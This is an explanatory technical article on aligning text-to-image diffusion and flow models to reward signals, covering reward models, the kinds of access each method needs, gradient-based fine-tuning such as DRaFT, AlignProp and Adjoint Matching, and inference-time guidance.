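# What access to the reward each image alignment method requires

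## Image generators, rewards and four kinds of access

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Stable Diffusion and FLUX are two widely used families. Their developers train them on huge collections of captioned images, which teaches them little besides how to produce similar images. A generator that has learned to do this well can still draw two cars when the prompt asks for three, or draw three cars in a way that nobody likes. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as modifying a model so that its outputs adhere to specified human preferences or values. It lists wrong counts and wrong colours among the failures.

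Aligning an image generator requires a judge, which can be a program or a person. The judge supplies a reward, a signal of how good an image is for a given prompt. Alignment methods differ in what they need from the judge, and the way a generator produces an image helps explain why.

### From noise to picture

Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images. During training, developers mix random noise into a clean image and have the network predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise, and training covers every noise level from slight noise to pure noise. To make a new image, the sampler starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing part of the predicted noise each time. The network receives the prompt at every step, so the noise gradually becomes an image that matches the prompt.

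Flow matching is a close relative, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe it as the dominant approach in recent image generation. Its arithmetic is simpler. A noisy image is a straight mixture of a clean image $x_0$ and pure noise $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

The noise level $t$ runs from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity $v = x_1 - x_0$, which points from the image to the noise, and sampling follows it backwards in small steps. Liu and colleagues run Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 40 steps to produce final images and for 10 steps to collect training samples.

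Partway through sampling, the model can estimate the finished image by subtracting all the remaining noise at once. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, give this denoised estimate as $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,\hat{v}$, where $\hat{v}$ is the network's current velocity. Early in sampling the estimate is blurry, since many different images could still emerge from the same noise.

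In the plain flow sampler, the same starting noise and prompt give the same picture. Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the same starting noise and prompt can lead to many pictures.

Most current generators run these steps on a much smaller array, called the latent, instead of on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder that compresses an image into a latent and a decoder that restores the image from it. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. The diffusion model runs all its steps on this grid, and the decoder then produces the pixels in a single pass. Judges assess pixels, so the latent has to be decoded first. A method that uses the judge's gradient also has to carry that gradient back through the decoder.

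### What the aligned model should produce

The obvious goal is the highest average reward. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, warn that a model trained on this alone may drift too far from the original, and they add a penalty for drifting. Over all possible distributions $q$ of images, they maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})$$

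Here $r(x)$ is the reward of image $x$, $p_{\text{pre}}$ is the original model's distribution, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far $q$ has moved from it. The solution has a simple form:

$$p_r(x) \propto p_{\text{pre}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\alpha\big)$$

If the original model produces two pictures equally often and one has a reward higher by $\alpha$, the aligned model produces that one about 2.7 times as often as the other. If the gap is $3\alpha$, it does so about 20 times as often. A small $\alpha$ concentrates the model on the pictures with the highest rewards, and a large one leaves it nearly unchanged. Many methods drop the penalty, and some leave the generator's weights unchanged and instead steer the sampling or pick the best of many samples.

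### The judges that recur

Most published work relies on the same few reward models. One is the LAION aesthetic predictor, a small network that Christoph Schuhmann, founder of the non-profit LAION, trained to predict how people would rate an image from 1 to 10. Its input is an embedding from CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one vector space. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the training ratings to an English-language photography contest site and to two groups of AI enthusiasts, one of 294 people and one of 18. They also ran the predictor on a large art collection. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, and to one of 762 by Picasso. As *ReNO* (2024) points out, the predictor also never receives the prompt, so if the prompt asks for a street with three cars, an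 attractive image of a street with none can score as well as one with three.

The other learned scorers take the prompt as input along with the image, and they are trained on human choices between images. They are reward models in the strict sense of neural networks that predict human judgments.

- ImageReward comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, who collected 136,892 comparisons from trained annotators.
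- PickScore comes from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, who fine-tuned CLIP on more than half a million choices by users of a public web app.
- The Human Preference Score (HPS) has gone through several versions. For the latest, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, put a small scoring head on a vision-language model, a network that reads images and text together, and trained it on 1.17 million comparisons.

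On the Pick-a-Pic test set, PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for a random baseline. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but their experts were friends and colleagues who judged images for other people's prompts without knowing what those people had in mind. Accuracy depends at least as much on the test set as on the model. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) reports that HPS v2 reached 65.7% on ImageReward's test set and 83.3% on its own. On that set, a single annotator agreed with the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time.

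Rule-based judges check facts about a picture. In GenEval, which Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) built to evaluate generators, an object detector locates the things in the picture, and a program passes or fails it by comparing their number, colours and positions with a templated prompt. For counting, the program includes only objects that the detector reports with a confidence of at least 0.9. GenEval agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. One known failure is that the detector may merge overlapping objects of the same type, such as cars parked along a street, into one.

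When Liu and colleagues turned GenEval into a training signal, they gave part marks for counting:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|N_{\text{gen}} - N_{\text{ref}}|}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

For the prompt "three cars on the street", a picture with three cars scores 1, one with two or four cars scores 2/3, and one with no cars scores 0. The reward for lettering is similar. Text recognition (OCR) software reads the words in the picture, and the reward is 1 minus the number of wrong characters divided by the length of the requested text, with a minimum of 0. A sign that reads PARKNG instead of PARKING scores 6/7.

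### Reward hacking

Each of these judges is a proxy for something broader that people want. Optimizing hard for the proxy can lead to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises while the images get worse by the broader standard. When Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the GenEval reward without the drift penalty, accuracy rose from 63% to 95%, but DeQA, a separate image quality score, fell from 4.07 to 2.77. With the penalty, accuracy also reached 95%, and DeQA fell only to 4.01. When they trained on PickScore without the penalty, quality scores held up, but the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical results.

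Other groups have also seen the damage. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) reports horizontal and vertical stripes across the images, and held-out scores that fall as the training reward rises. Wang and Yu acknowledge that their optimized images often contain far too much detail, and that a higher reward "does not necessarily equate to superior image quality."

These figures make hacking look easier to measure than it is, because researchers usually detect it with other learned scorers, which have their own biases. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps with the metrics they used to check it. If so, the stable quality scores in the PickScore run are weak evidence that quality held.

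### Four ways to reach a judge

Suppose a researcher uses PickScore to score an image generated from the prompt "three cars on the street" and has downloaded its public weights. PickScore encodes the prompt and the image as two vectors and multiplies them together. Every step is differentiable, so the researcher can compute how the score would change with each small change to the image. This is **gradient access**. For a 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour channels, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value, whereas the score is a single number. Methods such as DRaFT use this gradient to train the generator. The gradient won't necessarily lead towards an image with a third car, though. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore sometimes scores the more attractive image above the more faithful one.

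If the same PickScore network is behind an API, an online interface that accepts a picture and a prompt and returns a number, an outside researcher can no longer compute the gradient and has only **score access**, also called a black-box reward. The training method DDPO needs only this access. Each evaluation of one image is a reward query, and a method that learns from scores alone may need a great many.

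Downloading the weights of a detector that counts cars does not provide a useful gradient of the count. The detector is a differentiable network, but the confidence cut-off and the counting that follow are not. The count is discrete and stays constant under most small changes to the image, such as darkening one pixel on a bumper, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Someone with the weights could optimize the detector's raw confidences instead, but that would be a different objective from the count. The information available to a method therefore depends on both the reward and the researcher's access to it.

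**Stored comparisons** are a fixed set of image pairs, collected before training, each marked with the preferred image. A Pick-a-Pic record holds a prompt, two images and the user's choice or a tie. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) notes that each record also includes a user identifier, so one person's choices form a history. A record for the car prompt might pair a flat daylight picture of three cars with a glowing sunset picture of two, and mark the sunset as the winner. It doesn't include the reason for the choice or a rating of any other picture. Diffusion-DPO trains directly on such records.

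With **live human judgment**, a person compares images that the current model has just made. The person can decide whether a van, or a bonnet at the edge of the frame, counts as a car, even in images unlike any in the stored data. But people are slow and get tired. The Pick-a-Pic app looked similar to its users, who chose between two new images and then saw another new image replace the one they rejected. However, no generator learned from these choices as users made them. The choices were saved, so later training on them uses stored comparisons.

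Uehara and colleagues similarly distinguish rewards that are known and differentiable, rewards available only as a black box, and rewards that researchers must first learn from data. Anyone with the gradient also has the score, and two scores give a comparison. Getting scores from comparisons, or gradients from scores, requires a new model. Xu and colleagues used an archive of comparisons to train ImageReward, a network with a gradient, and researchers can likewise train a surrogate, a differentiable model that imitates a judge that has no gradient. The new model introduces its own prediction errors, which reward hacking exploits.

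### Numbers, rankings and unfinished pictures

The sunset record shows which picture won and nothing about the margin. It is a ranking signal: better or worse, but not by how much. Reward models that learn from such records turn them into numbers through a formula that Ma and colleagues attribute to earlier scorers:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers image 1 to image 2. If image 1 scores 1 point higher, that probability is about 73%. Only the gap between the scores enters the formula, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change the probability, and a single ImageReward score means very little. Estimating the gap takes many comparisons, because its size shows in how often raters agree, with close calls splitting them and easy ones not.

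The alignment target above has the reward in an exponent, so a ranking alone does not define it until the preferences are given numerical sizes. Confusing rankings with numbers also causes problems. Contestants on the photography site voted on how well a picture suited that contest's theme, and Taylor and colleagues criticize the LAION predictor for treating those votes as absolute ratings, comparable across themes.

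Timing also matters, because reward models learn from finished pictures and in the middle of sampling there is only a noisy latent. The usual workaround is to decode the denoised estimate and score that. Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward's scores through 40 sampling steps for one prompt with different starting noise. Every estimate scored low up to about step 15. The good ones began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, and the scores could reliably separate good pictures from bad only after about step 30. One prompt and one scorer are weak evidence for an exact threshold, but the general pattern is to be expected, since early estimates are blurry. Even a finished sample can be scored inaccurately if noise remains in it, and Wang and Yu attribute inaccurate rewards in two popular training methods to such leftover noise.

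Archives normally contain only finished pictures, and each verdict applies to the whole picture. If the prompt asked for three cars and the picture has only two, the record does not show whether the mistake happened early in generation, when the layout formed, or later. Lamba and colleagues call this the credit assignment problem, and any method that uses only a judgment of the final image has to deal with it.

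## Training on the reward's gradient: ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp

The usual way to train an image generator on a reward is reinforcement learning (RL). The generator makes images with some randomness in the sampling, the reward function scores them, and training makes the sampling steps that led to high scores more likely. This works with any reward function because it needs only the score. But many reward functions also have a gradient, and *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) argues that using RL on them "discards useful information." The popular reward models are neural networks with a gradient, and researchers can often rewrite or approximate other rewards to give them one, as Clark and colleagues did for JPEG compression.

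Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of RL in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, but in terms of noise. A reward model can supply a derivative for every colour value in the picture. RL ignores these derivatives and estimates the direction of improvement from a batch of scores, and the high variance of that estimate slows training. Both groups trained Stable Diffusion directly on the gradient and reported that it learned far faster than with DDPO.

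### From the score back to the weights

Sampling takes $N$ steps, from pure noise $z_N$ to the finished latent $z_0$. In a flow model, each step follows the velocity over a short distance $h_i$:

$$z_{i-1} = z_i - h_i\,v_\theta(z_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights. (The velocity also depends on the noise level and the prompt, which the formula leaves out.) The decoder $D$ turns $z_0$ into a picture $x = D(z_0)$, and the judge returns the score $r(x)$. The chain rule links the score to the weights:

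$$\frac{dr}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\;\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_0}\;\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}$$

The factor $\partial r/\partial x$ is the judge's gradient. The decoder's factor converts it into a gradient on the latent grid. The sampling factor is the hard one, because the same weights act at every step:

$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\left(I - h_j\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_j)}{\partial z_j}\right)\right] h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

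The sum has one term per step. The derivative at the right is the effect of the weights on the velocity at step $i$, and the bracket describes how that effect grows or shrinks over the remaining steps. The bracket is empty for the last step before the finished latent, and for the first of 50 steps it is a product of 49 matrices. DDIM, the deterministic diffusion sampler that both groups used, gives a sum of the same form with different coefficients. The methods differ mainly in which terms of this sum they keep.

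### One step near the end

Xu and colleagues kept a single term of the gradient. Their method, ReFL (reward feedback learning), uses a 40-step sampler and, in each training round, picks a random step between 30 and 40. The generator runs up to that step without recording anything for the gradient. It then makes one recorded network call, from which it computes a denoised estimate, and the reward model scores the decoded result. The gradient travels back through the reward model, the decoder and that one call. The range starts at step 30 because that is where ImageReward's scores of denoised estimates become reliable. Because the model overfits quickly, Xu and colleagues also scale the reward loss and add the ordinary pre-training loss on captioned images to keep the model close to its original state.

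They chose the step at random because, they report, training on the gradient of the last step alone was very unstable and gave bad results. Clark and colleagues trained that way and got slightly better scores than with ReFL. The two reports are hard to reconcile. Clark and colleagues capped the size of their gradients, but that can't explain the difference, because last-step training performed nearly the same with every cap they tried from 0.001 to 1,000. The two groups also trained on different reward models and updated different weights, which may matter more.

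### The whole chain, and why less of it worked better

In its plain form, DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) runs all 50 sampling steps, scores the finished image, and backpropagates the reward's gradient through every step, so the reward model never scores a blurry estimate.

This takes a lot of memory because carrying a gradient back through a network call requires the call's intermediate values, and there are 50 calls. Prabhudesai and colleagues reported that ordinary Stable Diffusion training takes about 20 GB for one image at a time, and that the full chain takes about 1 TB. Both groups reduced this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and gradient checkpointing. LoRA freezes a layer's original weights $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes $Wx + BAx$ and training changes only $A$ and $B$. In AlignProp, the method of Prabhudesai and colleagues, LoRA cut the trainable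 parameters from 800 million to about 800,000 and halved the memory to about 500 GB. Gradient checkpointing saves much more memory. DRaFT stores only the latent that enters each step, then reruns the network at that step during the backward pass to recover the intermediate values, which it discards after use. Checkpointing brought AlignProp down to 15 GB, which fits on one GPU, but roughly doubled the computation per training step.

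So the full gradient was affordable, but it turned out to be a poor one to train on. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 to maximize HPS v2 and scored the results with HPS v2 on test prompts:

| Training | Steps that carry the gradient | HPS v2 score |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT-50 (full chain) | all 50 | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT-30 | last 30 | 0.3116 |
| DRaFT-10 | last 10 | 0.3431 |
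| DRaFT-5 | last 5 | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT-1 | last 1 | 0.3467 |
| ReFL | 1, at a random late step | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT-LV | last 1, with re-noised copies | 0.3536 |

DRaFT-K, the truncated version, drops the longer products from the sum by blocking the gradient $K$ steps before the end. Clark and colleagues attribute the full chain's weakness to those products. If each step enlarged the gradient by a fifth, 49 steps would enlarge it about 7,600 times, and the early steps would dominate the sum. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the size of the gradient grew with $K$, and beyond $K = 30$ its direction was nearly at right angles to that of DRaFT-1. Capping the gradient very tightly helped DRaFT-50 considerably but didn't eliminate its disadvantage.

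A gradient from one step can improve more than the fine details of an image because the same weights serve every step, so what the model learns at the end carries over to the beginning. Clark and colleagues checked this by applying the trained LoRA weights only during the last few sampling steps. The images changed substantially only when those weights were active for at least 10 to 20 steps, even though training had sent a gradient through just one.

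DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes several gradients from each picture. It adds noise to the finished latent, at the level of the last sampling step, removes it with one network call, and scores the result. It repeats this with different noise and adds up the gradients. Each copy needs one extra forward and backward pass through the generator and the reward model, which is little computation compared with the 50 calls used to make the picture. With two copies, Clark and colleagues found the method about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1, for about 10% more computation.

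### Random truncation in AlignProp

Prabhudesai and colleagues also find that backpropagating through the full sampling chain fails, but in a different way. In the table above, DRaFT-50 fell short on the reward it was trained to maximize, whereas their full-chain model over-optimized its reward and within two epochs generated the same image for every prompt.

AlignProp also proposes a different remedy, which is to draw $K$ at random between 0 and 50 in each round. It argues that a short, fixed $K$ biases training towards the last steps, which mostly settle fine detail. Switching off its LoRA weights for ten sampling steps at a time showed that the early steps shape what is in the picture and the late steps shape its texture. With a random $K$, the last step receives a gradient almost every time and the first step about one time in fifty.

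With HPS v2 as the training reward, random truncation reached an average reward of 3.30, compared with 3.14 for $K = 10$ and 2.91 for $K = 1$. (These scores are on a different scale from the table's.) Clark and colleagues, using the same reward model, found $K = 1$ better than $K = 10$. The two experiments used different versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5 and 1.4), prompts and training lengths, and neither group tested the other's best variant, so it remains open how far back the gradient should go. In paired comparisons on Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 500 responses per question, raters preferred AlignProp's images to ReFL's for quality 71.2% of the time and for match to the prompt 65.0% of the time.

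### How much of the gain is real

The models in the table were trained on HPS v2, the same reward used to score them. When Clark and colleagues trained DRaFT-1 on PickScore instead, its HPS v2 score was only 0.2875, and its gain over the original model was less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPS v2. Changing the training prompts lowered the score much less, to 0.3332. Clark and colleagues say that transfer between reward functions works "fairly well", which seems generous.

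In the DRaFT paper's experiments, training on the LAION aesthetic predictor with the names of 45 animals as prompts improved the images at first, but they then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture. Randomly disabling 95% of the predictor's units during training did not prevent the collapse, and adding a bonus for images that differ from each other made them overly stylized. Models trained on human preferences drew lavish detail even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. The best fix was to multiply the LoRA weights by a number below 1 after training, which moves the model part of the way back to the original. The paper used 0.75 for the model whose pictures it showcases.

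All these figures date from 2023 and come from generators much smaller than the flow models researchers align now. The methods could rank differently on a larger model.

### Adjoint Matching

Methods like DRaFT increase the reward and rely on early stopping, a truncated gradient or scaled-down LoRA weights to keep the model close to the original. These measures don't guarantee that the model reaches the alignment target above, which is the original model's distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a gradient method that provably reaches this target.

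Adding a penalty for drifting from the original model at each sampling step does not produce the target distribution. The penalty compares sampling paths that begin from the same noise, so each starting noise keeps its original share of the output. Training then can't shift weight from a starting noise that tends to lead to two cars towards one that tends to lead to three. In the plain flow sampler, the starting noise fully determines the picture, so the ideal model under this penalty would be the original one.

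Their solution is to train with a sampler that adds so much noise along the way that the finished picture no longer depends on the start. They call this schedule memoryless. For the straight mixture of image and noise, with noise level $t$, its strength works out as

$$\sigma(t) = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}$$

which is infinite at pure noise and falls to zero at the finished picture. (In practice they shift it slightly to avoid dividing by zero.) After training, the plain sampler without added noise works too, and they prove that within this family of samplers no other training schedule allows such a free choice afterwards.

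Each training round generates a picture with the noisy sampler and computes the reward's gradient once, at the finished latent. It then carries that gradient back step by step through the frozen original model, which gives a vector $g_t$ at every noise level. Finally, it trains the new velocity $v_\theta$ by regression:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \left\| \frac{2}{\sigma(t)}\big(v_\theta(x_t) - v_{\text{pre}}(x_t)\big) + \sigma(t)\,g_t \right\|^2$$

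The loss is smallest when the new velocity is the old one minus $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma(t)^2 g_t$. Since sampling follows the velocity backwards, the minus sign moves the latent towards a higher reward. Training treats the latents and the vectors $g_t$ as constants, so it can process each step separately without keeping the whole chain in memory. Carrying $g_t$ back through the original model instead of the one in training also reduces computation by leaving out some terms that average to zero at the optimum.

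Adjoint Matching needs the reward's gradient only at finished images. If that gradient is zero, every $g_t$ is zero too, and the loss only keeps the model at the original. Unlike DRaFT, it also needs the reward's scale to be meaningful, because the reward appears in an exponent. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues multiplied ImageReward by a factor between 1,000 and 12,500. Larger factors generally gave better preference scores and less varied images.

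The Adjoint Matching paper tested the method on its own flow model at 512 by 512 pixels, trained every competing reward-based method on ImageReward for roughly the same time, and sampled without added noise. On HPS v2, the original model scored 17.89, DRaFT-1 24.37 and Adjoint Matching with the largest factor 24.49, a difference between the two trained models that is within the margin of error. A measure of how much the images for one prompt vary fell from 56.53 to 27.39 with DRaFT-1, but only to 37.24 with Adjoint Matching. DRaFT-40, which sends the gradient through 40 steps, came close to Adjoint Matching on both measures, with 24.06 on HPS v2 and 36.53 for variety. However, its images matched the prompts less well, and its HPS v2 score fell to 19.98 when the sampler added noise. Sending the gradient through many steps thus worked much better here than in the 2023 table, at least when sampling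 without added noise.

### When the gradient exists and when it helps

These methods all start from the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to the image. They therefore require the reward model's weights, and every operation between the pixels and the score must be differentiable, including any resizing before the network. The reward model can still split the prompt into discrete tokens, because the prompt stays fixed while the image changes.

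The score must also respond to small changes in the picture, as an object detector's confidence scores do. Clark and colleagues used OWL-ViT, a detector that takes a text query and returns boxes around matching objects, each with a confidence score. With the prompt "a bowl of fruit" and the query "strawberry", they rewarded the sum of the confidences, and the bowls filled with strawberries as training went on. They also reversed the reward to remove people from pictures of a farmers' market. Prabhudesai and colleagues similarly removed books from pictures whose prompts asked for an object and books. Their reward was $1 - c$, where $c$ is the detector's confidence score for books.

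DRaFT can train on a detector's confidence but not on its object count, because a small change to the image usually leaves the count unchanged. Suppose the prompt asks for three cars, and the detector finds two with a confidence of 0.95 each and a possible third with 0.40. With GenEval's cut-off of 0.9, the count is two. A small change to the image that raises the third confidence to 0.41 adds 0.01 to the sum of the confidences, but the count stays at two until the third confidence reaches the cut-off.

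The two objectives also differ because the sum of the confidences keeps rising with a fourth and a fifth car. A researcher could reward sums close to 3 instead, but then six smudges with a confidence of 0.5 each would get the highest reward.

Following a reward's gradient can produce useless results. Clark and colleagues deliberately tested this by training Stable Diffusion to make pictures of a mouse that a standard image classifier would label as a cat. The animals kept the shape of a mouse but took on the texture of a cat, which was evidently enough to get the cat label. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues warn that reward models are open to the same kind of exploit because they are neural networks.

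The last requirement is enough memory to run the backward pass through the judge, the decoder and the generator. The judges of 2023 were small, but Clark and colleagues note that a larger one could make DRaFT-LV computationally demanding, since it calls the judge for each re-noised copy, and they suggest a large image-captioning model as a future reward. They tried to save calls by computing the judge's gradient once, at the finished picture, and reusing it for the copies, but training became unstable and the model didn't learn. They suspect that the gradient at a picture may not hold for a slightly re-noised copy. If so, even a correct gradient is reliable only very close to the picture where the judge computed it.

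### Gradient training since 2023

Researchers have since extended the approach to stereo images and video. *Text2Stereo* (2025) applies AlignProp to Stable Diffusion to make the two views of a stereo image consistent with each other. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes VADER, which brings DRaFT's truncated gradient to video diffusion models, and T2V-Turbo, which avoids the long chain by training a distilled model that generates in one step. The paper also proposes a reward model that scores latents directly, so the gradient bypasses the decoder and the large judge. This saves memory but puts another learned model between the generator and the judgments that matter.

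On current image generators, the long chain is still the main difficulty. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu et al., 2026) describes two earlier attempts to shorten it. DRTune sends the gradient through a few scattered steps and blocks it at the input of each, so Jacobian products don't build up. LeapAlign replaces the chain with two long jumps between stored latents, keeping one gradient link between an earlier and a later step. But a single velocity approximates a long stretch of the path poorly, and training becomes unstable when a jump lands too far from the true latent.

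Their own method, FlowBP, runs the sampler once without a gradient and stores every latent and velocity. It then reruns a few chosen steps with the gradient on and rebuilds the finished latent from the stored velocities and the new ones. In the simplest variant, the gradient is the sum from the chain rule with every bracket removed:

$$\frac{dz_0}{d\theta} \approx -\sum_{i\in A} h_i\,\frac{\partial v_\theta(z_i)}{\partial\theta}$$

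Here $A$ is the set of chosen steps. Memory now depends on the number of steps in $A$, not on the length of the chain, and the gradient cannot explode. However, the gradient ignores how later steps respond to a change in an earlier one. Another variant restores a single dependence of this kind, with an adjustable strength. Wang and colleagues tested three variants on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.2-Klein, and report better results than earlier gradient methods on most measures of preference, quality and composition.

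## Following the reward's gradient while sampling: guidance and noise optimization

The reward gradient that DRaFT uses to update a generator's weights can instead adjust a single image during sampling. A user who wants strawberries in one image and no people in the next can use a different detector for each, without changing the generator.

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) contrasts this with the usual way of controlling a generator, which is to train it on one kind of input, such as text. It argues that using another kind of input requires training a new model, often from scratch. Kim (2026), in *VaLoP*, similarly argues that developers have to repeat fine-tuning for every reward, and that it changes the generator for all prompts. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024) adds that steering works on prompts that no training run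 covered. However, steering requires extra computation for every image.

### Adding the gradient to the denoising direction

The derivation starts from the alignment target, the original model's distribution multiplied by the exponential of the reward. Let $z_0$ be a finished latent, $r(z_0)$ the reward of the decoded picture and $z_t$ the noisy latent at noise level $t$. If the finished latents followed the target, the noisy ones would follow

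$$p^*_t(z_t) \propto p_t(z_t)\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(z_0)/\alpha}\,\big|\,z_t\big]$$

Here $p_t$ is the distribution of noisy latents under the original model, and the expectation covers all the finished pictures that could still come from $z_t$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\log p^*_t(z_t) = \nabla\log p_t(z_t) + \nabla\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(z_0)/\alpha}\,\big|\,z_t\big]$$

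The generator already supplies the first part, because its denoised estimate equals $(z_t + t^2\,\nabla\log p_t)/(1-t)$. The second part is the correction. When the reward varies little compared with $\alpha$, it is close to $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_t(z_t)$, where $V_t(z_t) = \mathbb{E}[r(z_0)\mid z_t]$ is the average reward of the pictures that could still come from $z_t$. Kim calls this average the value. Putting the correction into the denoised estimate, and then into the velocity, gives

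$$v^* = v - \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\nabla V_t(z_t)$$

At each step, the sampler subtracts the scaled gradient from the ordinary velocity. In practice, researchers tune the strength of this correction for each reward instead of deriving it from $\alpha$.

An identity that Kim proves makes the correction easier to picture:

$$\nabla V_t(z_t) = \frac{1-t}{t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\big[z_0,\,r(z_0)\,\big|\,z_t\big]$$

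If some of the pictures that could still come from a latent have three cars and others have two, the gradient of a reward for three cars points towards whatever distinguishes the three-car pictures. Once every possible picture has two cars, the reward no longer varies and the gradient is zero. Steering therefore has to happen before the picture's content is settled, and AlignProp's experiments showed that the early steps settle it.

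The value also changes smoothly when the reward is a count, because a small shift in the latent slightly changes the probability of getting three cars. One could estimate the value without gradients by finishing many pictures from the same latent and scoring them. Gradient methods avoid that computation by approximating the value, and they differ in how they get a useful score for a picture before it is finished.

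### Judging half-made pictures

In classifier guidance, the reward comes from a classifier trained on noisy images. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used one to steer a diffusion model towards a class $y$, such as "horse". By Bayes' rule, the distribution of noisy images of class $y$ is proportional to $p_t(z_t)\,p(y\mid z_t)$, so the correction is the gradient of the classifier's log-probability, $\nabla\log p(y\mid z_t)$. Multiplying this gradient by a scale factor to strengthen it made the pictures more realistic but less varied. The models outperformed the best image generators of the time on a standard measure of realism.

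However, somebody has to collect labelled images and train a classifier on them at every noise level, as *Uni-Classifier* (2026) notes. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier altogether. They trained one generator to work both with and without the condition, and exaggerated the difference between its two predictions:

$$v = v_{\text{empty}} + \omega\,(v_{\text{prompt}} - v_{\text{empty}})$$

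Stable Diffusion 3.5 typically uses this formula with $\omega$ around 4.5. The formula makes images follow the prompt more closely, but it can't incorporate an external reward because both predictions come from the generator.

Universal guidance applies an ordinary judge, trained on clean pictures, to the denoised estimate. The formula in *GUIDE* (2024), put into the notation used here, replaces the gradient of the value with

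$$g_t = \nabla_{z_t}\, r\big(D(\hat z_0(z_t))\big)$$

where $\hat z_0$ is the denoised estimate and $D$ the decoder. Each step sends a gradient back through the judge, the decoder and one call to the generator. No one has to train anything, and any judge with a useful gradient will do. For class labels, *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) reports that off-the-shelf classifiers, after some calibration, improved leading diffusion models by up to 20% at almost no extra cost.

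The weakness is that the denoised estimate is an average. If a latent could become a street with three cars on the left or three on the right, the estimate shows six faint cars. A reward model trained on clean photographs has had no training on such images, and its score for the average picture equals the average of its scores for the two possible pictures only if the reward is linear in the latent. The mismatch is largest early in sampling, when ImageReward's scores also failed to separate good pictures from bad.

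A third approach trains the reward model on noisy latents, usually by building it out of a generator, which has already learned to process them. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces one such model, LRM, and a training method that relies on it, LPO. Unlike ordinary reward models, LRM skips the decoder and takes the noise level as an input. Its developers trained it on Pick-a-Pic comparisons after adding equal noise to both pictures, assuming that the preferred picture stays preferable. This assumption often fails. If the winner has finer detail but only two of the three requested cars, noise hides the detail first and the loser then looks better. In more than 70% of the Pick-a-Pic pairs, the winner scored lower than the loser on either aesthetics or match to the prompt. The developers therefore kept only 168,539 of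 511,840 pairs, mostly those in which the winner did at least as well on several automatic scores.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, handle the same problem by making the training labels count for less as noise grows. In their model, DiNa-LRM, the probability that a person prefers picture 1 to picture 2 is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{2\,(2t^2 + 0.01)}}\right)$$

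where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap of 0.2 between the scores means a 92% preference for clean pictures but only 55% at noise level 0.8. So when the model can't tell two noisy latents apart, training doesn't push it to invent a difference.

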